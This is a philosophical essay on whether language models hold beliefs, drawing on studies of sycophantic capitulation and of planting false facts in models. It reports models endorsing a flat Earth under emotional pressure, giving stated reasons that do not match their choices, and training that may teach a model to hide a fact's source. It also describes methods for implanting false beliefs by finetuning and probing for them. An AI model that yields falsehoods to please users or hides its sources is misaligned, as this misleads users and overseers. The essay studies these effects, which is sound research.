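Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that dispositionalists can't account for how a belief explains an action, as when Joe goes to the fridge because he believes there is beer in it. If the belief partly consists of a disposition to go to the fridge, the belief seems to be the thing that needs explaining. Something also has to happen in Joe's mind before his disposition leads to action, just as something has to hit a fragile glass before it breaks.

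A dispositionalist could answer that whatever underlies the disposition causes the action. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that no known type of brain state corresponds to a particular belief, so the underlying cause would have to be a mental representation. The theory would then be representationalism. Denying that beliefs cause anything does not help either, because people infer new beliefs from old ones, and inference is a causal process.

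They also cite an experiment on sorting cards. People asked to pick out the "spades and clubs" are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although these are the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by saying that the second group represents the task in a more complicated way, with negations. A dispositionalist can only report that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly.

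Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also answer Schwitzgebel's puzzles. They say that Geraldine has two contradictory beliefs, stored separately. Talk of teenagers and drugs activates both, and she relieves the resulting discomfort by being harsh about her friend. In the planets case, people should be quicker to agree with a belief they have stored than with one they have to infer, other things being equal, and researchers can test this by timing their responses.

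In response to the causal argument, Schwitzgebel says that "because" doesn't have to introduce an internal cause. We say a glass broke because it was fragile, and that the slope of a curve increases because its equation is exponential. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that a trait such as conscientiousness can help explain and predict what someone does, but they want a theory of belief to supply the mechanism as well. They think we should identify belief with whatever best explains the generalisations psychologists find.

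They are right that dispositions alone don't explain the card sorting. But their evidence comes from humans, and a dispositionalist can accept that human beliefs depend on representations while denying that an alien's or a machine's beliefs must depend on them too. Even if a belief is the internal cause of a pattern of behaviour, researchers usually need to find the pattern before looking for its cause.

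### Talking models out of the round Earth

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how well models keep to some very basic claims under pressure. By a "core belief" they mean one that many other beliefs depend on, so people protect it even when they can't answer an argument against it. They chose five candidates:

- the Earth is round;
- the Moon landings happened;
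- evolution is true;
- Madrid is the capital of Spain;
- 2 + 2 = 4.

They tested eight models in late 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had five conversations about each claim.

The researchers first asserted the opposite of the claim, and the models rejected that assertion. Without offering any evidence about the claim itself, the researchers then appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model merely repeats its training data, used its concessions against it and criticised how it argued. A model failed if, in at least one of the five conversations, it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one.

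Every model failed at least once. The eight older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and emotional appeals were enough to sway all of them. When a user asked GPT-4o to trust the user's judgement over its own, it said the Earth was flat and described the sun as circling overhead like a lamp. Some of the newer models resisted emotional appeals but gave way to sceptical arguments. They conceded that they couldn't check their own reasoning without relying on it, and then that they couldn't justify rejecting the false claim.

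Sokol and colleagues conclude that these weren't core beliefs under the conditions they tested, which leaves open whether they were beliefs at all. They don't report how often the models failed, or how many failures were endorsements rather than suspensions of judgement, which are much smaller lapses. A student who has just read Descartes may concede that she can't be certain the Earth is round and still book a flight around the world. The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently, with the conversation ending at the first failure in one place and always running for 20 turns in another. The difference matters because a model that soon returns to the truth seems more likely to have been humouring the user than to have changed its mind.

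For a dispositionalist, the study's main gap is that it recorded only what the models said in these conversations. If GPT-4o had then planned a flight from Tokyo to Los Angeles across the Pacific, its statement that the Earth is flat would look like Joe's silence about his beer, with the model's wish to please as the excuse. The prompts did tell the models not to merely play along, but a model could pretend to follow that instruction. However, a model that never changed its mind would fail a different test, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence.

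### Stated reasons and actual choices

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) examined whether the reasons models give match the pattern in their choices. In one set of problems, a model was given ratings of low, medium or high for each drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. It had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years, then name the attribute that mattered most. Other problems were about public policies and software. The study used four relatively small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each in two versions, one with more reasoning than the other.

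From a model's choices in 400 problems on a subject, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute, using the formula

logit Pr(A) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ β<sub>f</sub> · d<sub>f</sub>

Here Pr(A) is the probability that the model chooses option A, and β<sub>0</sub> measures any general preference for the option labeled A. For each attribute f, d<sub>f</sub> is how many levels better A is than B, and β<sub>f</sub> is the attribute's weight. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.3 for durability, β<sub>0</sub> is zero and the drugs tie on adherence. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability but two levels worse on safety, the sum is 2 + 0.3 − 1.6 = 0.7. The model should choose A about 67% of the time, mainly because of efficacy. If it chooses A but its explanation cites durability as the main reason, the explanation doesn't match the weights.

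On 100 new problems per subject, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that gave every attribute equal weight. The stated reason matched the formula's in only 61.0% of cases. Some mismatches occurred when attributes were nearly tied, and where one attribute was clearly ahead, the mismatch rate fell to 11%. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models named it only about 0.2% of the time.

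Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases in which the model and the formula differed on the main reason for a choice. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the choice in 59.2% of them, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore the better guide to what drove the choice, though the stated reason often mattered too.

Freedman and Toni claim only that the models have a weak form of superficial belief, limited to decisions like these. A model whose answers rank durability as most important while its choices follow efficacy is rather like Ellen, who states one rule about Spanish nouns and follows another.

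### How much variation belief allows

People's responses depend on wording too. Schwitzgebel can recognise the surnames of many people he knew at college but can't produce them unprompted, and the card sorters did worse when their instructions contained negations. So believing something can't require giving the same response to every version of a question.

Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four arrangements, changing the order of the attributes and swapping the options, and sampled three answers per arrangement. On average, pairs of these 12 answers agreed on the choice 73% of the time. Choosing one drug ten times and the other twice would give 70% agreement, and tossing a coin would give about 50%.

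This average doesn't settle whether the models had stable views. Someone with firm opinions about efficacy and safety might still choose differently on different days if two drugs are nearly equal. But if one drug is clearly better by the weights the model itself gives to efficacy and safety, swapping the drugs' positions shouldn't change its choice. Researchers therefore need to know which problems produce the changes. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered reworded and translated questions fairly consistently when the questions concerned simple facts, but less consistently when they concerned controversial topics, much as one would expect of people.

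Neither experiment gave people the same test, so neither provides a human score to use as a pass mark. How much variation to accept depends partly on what the attribution is for. Someone who uses a chatbot to look up capital cities can say that it believes Madrid is the capital of Spain, even if a determined sceptic could get it to change its answer. A hospital that uses a model to compare two drugs needs an answer that doesn't depend on which drug is mentioned first.

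## Inferential integration with other states

A belief is inferentially integrated when it can combine with many of the believer's other states, on any subject, to yield new conclusions and actions. A doctor who believes that one drug is safer than another would take this into account when writing a leaflet for patients or ordering next month's stock. A model could recommend the safer drug however a hospital words its question and still not use the fact that it is safer in either of those tasks.

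### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) defended the everyday distinction between beliefs and the other mental states that help produce them, which he called "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. The standard example is grammar. English speakers notice at once that "Who do you think that left?" sounds wrong and "Who do you think left?" sounds fine. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky explain this by saying that speakers tacitly know a rule, though few speakers can state it.

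Stich argued that such states lack two features of beliefs. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness, so people can normally call them to mind and report them. They are also inferentially integrated, so that almost any belief can help someone reach almost any conclusion, given suitable other beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she comes to believe that English has the rule, she will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But her tacit knowledge of the same rule may have guided her speech since childhood without leading her to that conclusion.

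Vision is another example. Your brain works out how far away a cup is partly by comparing the images from your two eyes. You can use the belief that the cup is within reach for any purpose, whereas the small differences between the images contribute only to seeing. Gilbert Harman denied that this distinction was real, and the differences between the images do lead to a belief about the cup. But Stich's argument requires only that they lead to very few other beliefs.

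A state can have one of the two features without the other. A later blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is disposed to judge that English has the rule, and who believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but who is not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. The post distinguishes beliefs by their tendency to cause conscious experiences, so its criterion does not require integration. But one could also say that she believes English has the rule and has failed to draw the inference. If so, a state can still be a belief when some inferences are missed, though how many is an open question.

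It is easy to check whether a language model can report a fact but very hard to check whether anything in it is conscious, so integration is the more practical test for machines.

### Evans's rat

Wright (1986) recounts an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A rat that gets sick from a poisonous food learns to avoid it, and people might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. Evans thought they should not take this seriously, because beliefs produce behaviour by interacting with desires and intentions, whereas the rat's state only keeps it away from the food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous might throw it out, warn a guest, sue the manufacturer or set it out to kill rats, depending on what else she believes and what she wants.

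In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans added a requirement he called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any property G they understand, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. For example, someone who can think that the mushroom is poisonous and the bread is stale can also think that the bread is poisonous and the mushroom is stale. A language model at least appears to meet this requirement, since it can discuss almost any such recombination. But the constraint only concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, not whether the thinker will use a particular belief when it is relevant.

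Evans proposed a way to find out what knowledge produces a speaker's answers. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned all 100 separately, while another learned the 20 words and how to combine them. They would give the same answers, but if the second speaker forgot what one name meant, she would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. Evans didn't count her knowledge of the name's meaning as a belief, because it serves only to understand this language, much as the state that makes a rat avoid a food serves only that purpose. His method is still useful for studying beliefs, since we can change one piece of information and see what else changes.

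### How to test for integration

Researchers can test for integration by choosing a proposition and working out some of its consequences, from obvious ones to ones that require several further beliefs. They can then give the system tasks in which these consequences matter, without mentioning the proposition, and compare its responses with those of a similar system that lacks the supposed belief.

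Researchers can best test inferential integration with a falsehood. Bakers usually bake cakes at about 350°F (177°C), and a language model was trained on many recipes, oven manuals and bakery guides written by people who know this. It could therefore get the consequences of this fact right because it has memorised each of them separately. But if researchers make the model accept that the right temperature is 450°F (232°C), it can't have picked up the consequences of that claim from ordinary text.

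In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with the cake temperature and 23 other false facts. The table shows some of their baking tasks and the extra beliefs each seems to require.

| Task | What the model has to add | Response that fits the false fact |
|---|---|---|
| State the right temperature for a cake | Nothing | 450°F |
| Write code for a smart oven | Ovens need settings for common foods | A cake setting of 450°F |
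| Advise on safety in a commercial bakery | Hotter ovens cause worse burns | Precautions suited to 450°F |
| Estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance | Hotter ovens wear out sooner | A higher estimate |

If the model fails the last task, it may just not know that hotter ovens wear out sooner. One way to check is to tell an unaltered model to suppose that cakes bake at 450°F and ask it for the same estimate. If its estimate goes up, ignorance about ovens isn't the problem.

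### Planting false facts

Slocum and colleagues did most of their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They divided the 24 facts into four grades according to how plausible the model was likely to find them:

- nine were blatantly false, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance or that the Berlin Wall was a hoax by Western intelligence;
- five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air;
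- five concerned events before the model's training data ended, such as that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, when in fact they voted to keep them;
- five concerned later events, about which the model had no information.

The cake fact was in the blatant group. It came with advice to use frozen butter and to add vinegar, olive oil and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

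For each falsehood, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They tried three ways of getting the model to accept it. In the first, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message), and the researchers used the one that worked best. In the second, an algorithm called AlphaEdit changed a small part of the weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F for cakes. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, papers and other documents that treated the falsehood as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Another version of Claude judged whether each response fitted the falsehood or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. A high score therefore means that most of the unambiguous responses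 fitted the falsehood.

AlphaEdit did badly, often planting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompting and finetuning both led models to use the facts in related tasks and in reasoning several steps away, though less reliably in practical tasks when the fact was blatantly false. One invented fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the prompted and finetuned models both recommended it and cited the invented research, while the AlphaEdit model weighed up both options and never mentioned the research. Finetuned models also gave answers that fitted the planted facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the generated documents were in English.

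The generated documents used to finetune the models drew on descriptions that already included implications of each fact, so a model might sometimes recall a consequence instead of working it out. Some tasks also contained hints, such as one that asked for a better trading program and mentioned that traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentages. The researchers told the judge to discount anything a model could have inferred from the task itself, which reduces the effect of these hints but may not remove it.

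Another comparison shows why direct questions are not enough. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them, with all the documents paraphrasing a single description at one extreme. The variety of the documents made little difference to how the models answered direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on the indirect tasks. Two models can therefore give the same answers about the cake temperature but differ greatly in how well they use it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues conclude that variety forces a model to integrate the fact with its existing knowledge. Varied documents are also more likely to cover something close to the test, so integration is at best part of the explanation.

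To be well integrated, a belief has to affect the conclusions it bears on and no others. A model that had learned invented trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for a disease of the nervous system, might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. A person who brought up the same drug trial in every conversation would seem obsessed with it, which is different from believing it. Including ordinary web pages in the training mix and putting a special tag at the start of each generated document both reduced these irrelevant mentions, but neither eliminated them.

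### Belief and supposition

The success of prompting is a problem for using integration as a criterion for belief. Someone who merely supposes that cakes bake at 450°F can also infer that bakeries need stricter safety rules. Suppositions combine very well with beliefs, so integration can't be enough for belief. But people stop relying on a supposition when they have a reason to care about the truth.

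Slocum and colleagues tested for this by telling an unaltered model to pretend that a false claim was true, which it did convincingly in ordinary tasks. They then created situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm. For the subtle falsehoods and the false reports of earlier events, the pretending model gave up the falsehood much more often than the finetuned model did. This fits Evans's idea that a belief affects what you do whatever your goal, including preventing harm.

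In other tests, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that contained the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often went back to the truth, while finetuned models mostly kept to the planted fact unless it was blatantly false. The finetuned model for the Kansas vote still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written the text, it disputed a minor point about the status of a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

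Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate experiment with six facts, the researchers varied how much the model Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. Its position rarely changed as it reasoned. In one case, its reasoning included the usual advice of 350°F for cakes, but its answer was still 450°F.

This persistence shows that the models weren't just following an instruction, but some of it counts against integration. When a well-integrated belief conflicts with known facts, the believer should either give it up or change something else. When the researchers pointed out well-known facts that contradicted a planted one, the finetuned models often did neither, and replied vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding. They were more likely to change their answers when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But unaltered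 models were about as easily swayed by a search that returned the falsehood, so this seems to reflect a general tendency to accept authoritative text.

The planted facts still had some connection to the models' existing knowledge. Slocum and colleagues measured how likely the original model was to choose each falsehood over the truth in multiple-choice questions. In most of their tests, this likelihood accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how successfully finetuning planted the falsehoods. This would be surprising if the model stored each new fact in isolation, because a falsehood about gravity should then be as easy to plant as one about a golfer.

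### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. They trained one to distinguish true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, then applied it to the planted facts. After either prompting or finetuning, the probe usually classified the planted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except when the falsehood was blatant. Because the prompted models abandoned the planted facts so easily, this result doesn't show whether a model believes a claim or only goes along with it. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's readings changed more for prompted models than for finetuned ones, which suggests a difference between the two.

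They then tried a harder test, which they called adversarial probing. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't planted. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 and checked whether it could tell true from false on the one left out. They included planted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting which facts came from generated documents.

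The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found no weighted sum of the activations that separated the falsehoods it missed from things the model had learned normally. When they left out the planted true facts, however, the probe identified more of the falsehoods about earlier events, so finetuning leaves traces unrelated to truth.

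A probe's ability to pick out a planted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which might indicate something like supposition. It also used features associated with things being normal, perhaps because the generated documents kept describing their facts as surprising. People may remember that a fact surprised them and still believe it. These probes don't establish whether the model uses the difference between planted and ordinary facts when it answers questions, which is what matters for integration.

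### The inverse-cube law

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two objects is F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>, where G is a constant, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses and r is the distance between them. Slocum and colleagues planted a false version with r<sup>3</sup> in place of r<sup>2</sup>. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the false one.

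The false law also has consequences that conflict with a great deal of astronomy. For a planet in a circular orbit, the force must equal the planet's mass times 4π<sup>2</sup>r/T<sup>2</sup>, where T is the time it takes to go round the sun. T<sup>2</sup> is therefore proportional to r<sup>3</sup> under the real law and to r<sup>4</sup> under the false one, so a planet four times as far from the sun as the Earth would take 16 years to go round instead of 8. Under the false law, a small disturbance would also send a planet spiralling into the sun or away from it, so a consistent believer in that law would have to explain why the planets are still in orbit.

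The finetuned model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

The request for criticism signaled that there was an error to find, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Kansas model received the same kind of request and missed the planted falsehood. The gravity model evidently still had the real law stored and could use it to look for errors. It might also have treated the false law as a convention for solving exercises, as a student might use a formula that she thinks the examiner wants. The estimates about distant planets count against this, since they go beyond textbook exercises. Slocum and colleagues publish transcripts of the robustness tests only for the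 Kansas vote, so it is hard to tell how the gravity model justified its change of position.

Neither law meets Evans's standard very well, since the model uses one in calculations and the other when looking for errors. If both are beliefs, the model contradicts itself and is irrational. If neither is, the model may instead be what *Are language models rational?* calls arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

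### Divided minds

People also hold inconsistent beliefs. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis wrote that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true. Lewis said his beliefs were divided into fragments, and different fragments guided him on different occasions. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

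Andy Egan has argued that this sort of division can be useful. If your senses or your reading sometimes give you false beliefs automatically, the division keeps them from spreading to everything else you think. Finetuning seems to work automatically in the same way. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, but the warning weakened their belief only in the blatantly false facts. For a system that learns like this, some isolation between old and new information might be a useful precaution.

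Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo go further and describe a person's state of mind with a table that lists what information is available for each purpose. For example, you may struggle to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" does. Similarly, a table could list r<sup>3</sup> for the gravity model when it is solving problems and r<sup>2</sup> when it is criticising a text. This summary is accurate, but it doesn't show that the entries are beliefs, because a table could equally describe the rat, with one entry for meals and blanks for every other purpose.

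Demanding perfect integration from machines would be unfair, since people don't have it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that when people say one thing and act as if another were true, the states behind their words and their actions are equally good candidates for belief, because both are imperfectly integrated and imperfectly sensitive to evidence. Some philosophers hold instead that what people say expresses their real belief, because the state behind their actions is too crude to be one. By the paper's reasoning, we shouldn't assume that the gravity model's real opinion is the one it gives as a critic.

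Unlike the rat's aversion, Lewis's mistaken belief about Princeton could have served many purposes. He could have used it to give directions, draw a map or work out which side of the street would be in the shade. A fragment can be this useful on its own subject even when it is cut off from another fragment, whereas tacit grammar contributes only to language. Lewis also reconciled his fragments once he considered them together. A reasonable standard therefore allows a belief to be isolated from some other states, as long as it serves many purposes and the believer can usually resolve a conflict after noticing it.

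The Kansas fact serves many purposes but does less well on resolving conflicts, where the gravity model does better. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues first obtained answers that fitted the planted facts, then asked the models to criticise those answers and try again. For blatantly false facts, the second answers agreed with the falsehood much less often. However, the correction lasts only for that conversation because the weights don't change, so the next user with a physics problem is likely to get r<sup>3</sup> again. This isn't a decisive objection to attributing beliefs, since someone with severe amnesia might also correct the same mistake every day, and we would still say that he had beliefs. But it makes sense to attribute the false law to the gravity model only with a qualification, such as that it relies on that law in calculations.

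### Facts in a tag

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, have since created fragments of this kind deliberately. They trained a model to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its system prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing the fact it supported, and the documents covered thousands of facts. They then filled the tag with facts the model had never seen. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one task was to plan a trip to Canada's capital that allowed for the climate and altitude.

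A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without attributing it to the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate for the main model, the small Qwen3-8B, rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model also used the facts to debug code and give advice. But it gave them up more easily under pressure than models trained on a single fact, and it often cited the prompt when the facts concerned events after its training data ended.

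Sutradhar and Roger also examined the activations for signs of words such as "false" and "mistaken". These signs appeared when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but in the trained model they were hardly more common for false facts than for true ones. This suggests the trained model was not secretly rejecting the false facts. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for acting on the facts without mentioning the tag. They warn that this might have taught it to hide where a fact came from without making it believe the fact more deeply.

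These facts are fairly well integrated when the tag is present and are meant to have no effect when it is absent. This resembles supposition, except that the model presents the fact as its own knowledge. One could attribute a belief to the model while it processes text containing the tag, but hardly to the model in general. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the fact.

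They also found that training Qwen3-8B on a single false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones. They tested this by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and places they had made up, such as the Ondari River. The effect may have been smaller in the earlier experiments by Slocum and colleagues, who used a larger model and mixed in ordinary web pages. But a model that has become more willing to accept claims in general would also accept the consequences of a planted fact more readily. Tests of integration therefore need to include falsehoods unrelated to the training data.

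## Rational evaluability and the norms of belief

If a friend tells you that cakes bake at 450°F, you can ask her why she believes it. She may point to a cookbook or admit that she has no idea, and her answer helps you decide whether her belief is justified. It makes no sense to ask a toaster that runs too hot for its reasons. Many philosophers think that being open to this kind of evaluation is essential to belief. A belief is correct only if it is true, and people can criticise the believer for holding it against the evidence.

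The standards of rationality apply to both rational and irrational systems. A rational system mostly meets them, and an irrational one falls short. They don't apply to an arational system, like the toaster, so only calling a system arational counts against its having beliefs. A critic who calls the gravity model irrational has conceded that it has beliefs. A list of a chatbot's blunders therefore can't show by itself that the chatbot believes nothing.

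### Truth as the standard for belief

Assuming and imagining, like believing, involve treating something as true. A detective can assume that the butler is guilty to see what would follow. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, identify two differences between these attitudes and belief. First, people keep an assumption as long as it is useful, whereas beliefs respond at least somewhat to evidence. Second, a belief is correct if and only if it is true. If the butler turns out to be innocent, the detective's assumption may still have been worth making, but a belief in his guilt would have been incorrect.

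Their argument for this standard of correctness starts from a feature of deliberation they call transparency. When a president announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, a listener may wonder whether to believe it. She can answer only by considering whether Iraq has them, not whether the belief would be comforting or good for her career. Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, had pointed out that finding the claim true settles whether to believe it, without her having to remind herself that it is good to believe truths.

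Shah and Velleman use wishful thinking to argue that responsiveness to evidence doesn't explain why only evidence can influence someone who is deliberating about what to believe. If beliefs had to respond to evidence alone, a father's wishful conviction that his son is innocent wouldn't be a belief. If they only had to respond to evidence to some extent, other considerations could influence such deliberation too, and they can't. Shah and Velleman conclude that the standard of correctness is part of the concept of belief, so anyone who asks what to believe is already applying it. The father can avoid applying it because he never asks himself what to believe.

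Velleman had tried to derive the standard from the idea that belief aims at truth, much as an archer's target determines what counts as a good shot. But people aren't aiming at anything when they look out of the window and come to believe that it is raining. Any mechanism that tracks the truth could be said to "aim" at it in a looser sense, but Shah objected that how a mechanism works doesn't settle how its results ought to turn out, and Velleman gave up the derivation.

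Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, reply that the only plausible norm connecting belief to truth is a permission to believe something if and only if it is true, since nobody has a duty to believe every trivial truth, such as how many leaves are on a tree. But a permission would leave the listener free not to believe that Iraq has the weapons even after she finds out that it does, so it can't explain why her discovery settles whether to believe it. Perhaps the discovery settles this because people who wonder whether to believe something want to get it right.

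Both explanations of transparency are compatible with the idea that beliefs respond to evidence, which is the part researchers can test in a machine. On Shah and Velleman's view, a researcher who says that a finetuned model believes cakes bake at 450°F implies that the model is mistaken, but she doesn't imply this if she says the model is only supposing it.

### Giving reasons and recognising mistakes

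Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), discusses a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A child may be no more accurate than the parrot, but she can also say that the thing is coloured, deny that it is green and defend her claim by mentioning that the light is good. Brandom concludes that the parrot hasn't claimed anything, because a claim must be able to serve as a reason for other claims and to need reasons itself.

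A chatbot that receives only text is nearly the reverse of the parrot. It can't see what colour anything is, but it will readily explain that red things are coloured and offer arguments for almost any claim. But Freedman and Toni's results suggest that these arguments may have little to do with why it gave its answer. Brandom also thinks that someone who makes a claim becomes responsible for defending or withdrawing it. A chatbot can do this within a conversation, but without a record of earlier conversations, it can't defend or withdraw what it told someone yesterday.

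Donald Davidson held that having beliefs takes more than the ability to give reasons. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, which requires having the concept of belief. He later gave the example of someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson took this surprise to involve realising that the belief was false.

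This requirement seems to exclude dogs and babies, which is a good reason to doubt it. When a dog finds its bowl unexpectedly empty, it behaves as if surprised. It is simpler to say that the dog expected food and didn't find any than that it formed an opinion about its earlier beliefs. If this is right, a believer must be able to make mistakes and react to them but doesn't have to think of them as mistakes. Language models write fluently about mistakes, so tests should examine whether they react to their own in the right way.

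The philosopher G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" seems to offer another way to test for an understanding of belief. The sentence could easily be true, but asserting it would be absurd, because asserting that it is raining means presenting yourself as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind, all spoken by a character called Robin. Nearly all the models judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin was only reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet. Models that reasoned before answering then accepted her sentence 53 percentage points more often on average, compared with a rise of 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

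These judgements don't seem to come from reasoning about Robin's beliefs. In one scenario, Robin's evidence supported a claim but she still believed it was false. When asked what she could say, the models answered that she would deny the claim. But when asked who might say Moore's sentence, they included Robin in the same situation. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

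Reasoning perfectly about Robin wouldn't show that a model had beliefs, just as spotting an illegal chess move doesn't show that someone is playing. We would need to know whether the model's own assertions express what it takes to be true. A chatbot that has learned to deny having beliefs will say that Paris is the capital of France and then, if asked, that it believes nothing, which is very close to Moore's sentence. Either the denial is false or the remark about Paris wasn't a genuine assertion, and we can't tell which from the chatbot's judgements about Robin.

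### The ability to revise a belief

If you believe there is coffee in the pot and then see that the pot is empty, you stop believing it. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that every belief must be open to this kind of revision:

1. If someone has a belief and has strong enough evidence against it, which nothing else undermines, she has a rational obligation to revise it.
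2. If someone has a rational obligation to revise a mental state, she is able to do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. Therefore, if someone has a belief and has such evidence against it, she is able to revise it with the mechanisms and skills she already has.

Other obligations, such as a moral duty, can outweigh the obligation to revise a belief. Revising a belief can mean holding it less strongly, suspending it or dropping it. The revision doesn't have to be voluntary. People can't choose whether to recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but they are still able to do it.

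Helton requires only the ability to revise a belief in light of contrary evidence, because people are often reluctant to change their minds. Experiments suggest that they cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence but moderate them when encouraged to consider it. Helton also places no condition on how beliefs begin. Some psychologists think that people automatically believe whatever they entertain, at least at first. If so, a theory that required beliefs to be formed in response to good evidence would imply that people have hardly any beliefs, and Helton thinks any theory should avoid that result. So on Helton's view, the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted in their models with fabricated documents can still be beliefs.

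It is harder to say whether the models can revise any beliefs they have. Nothing a user says changes a model's weights. The developers could retrain the model, but then they would be the ones changing it, and Helton requires an ability that the believer already has. Within a conversation, though, the model can change its position in response to evidence. This is enough to attribute a revisable belief to the model in that conversation, but it doesn't make the information in the weights revisable in Helton's sense.

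A test of this ability also has to show that the model changes its answer because of the evidence. Some of the models that Sokol and colleagues tested stopped saying the Earth is round after a user appealed to friendship and trust. Changing an answer to please someone does not demonstrate the ability Helton describes. Researchers could give one copy of a model good evidence against a claim and another copy only flattery, and compare how often each changes its answer.

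On Helton's condition, a person with a delusion that no evidence could shift doesn't believe it, even if she sincerely asserts it, acts on it and draws conclusions from it on every subject. Most people would say that she does believe it, and Helton accepts that the theory departs from ordinary usage. Someone who finds this implausible can reject the second premise and say that the deluded person ought to revise her belief even though she can't. The ability to revise a state in response to evidence would then still be a good sign that the state is a belief, but not a necessary condition.

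### Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang go further and argue that a sufficiently bad response to evidence would show that a system doesn't think at all. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, defend an argument that can be put like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
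3. Therefore, language models do not think.

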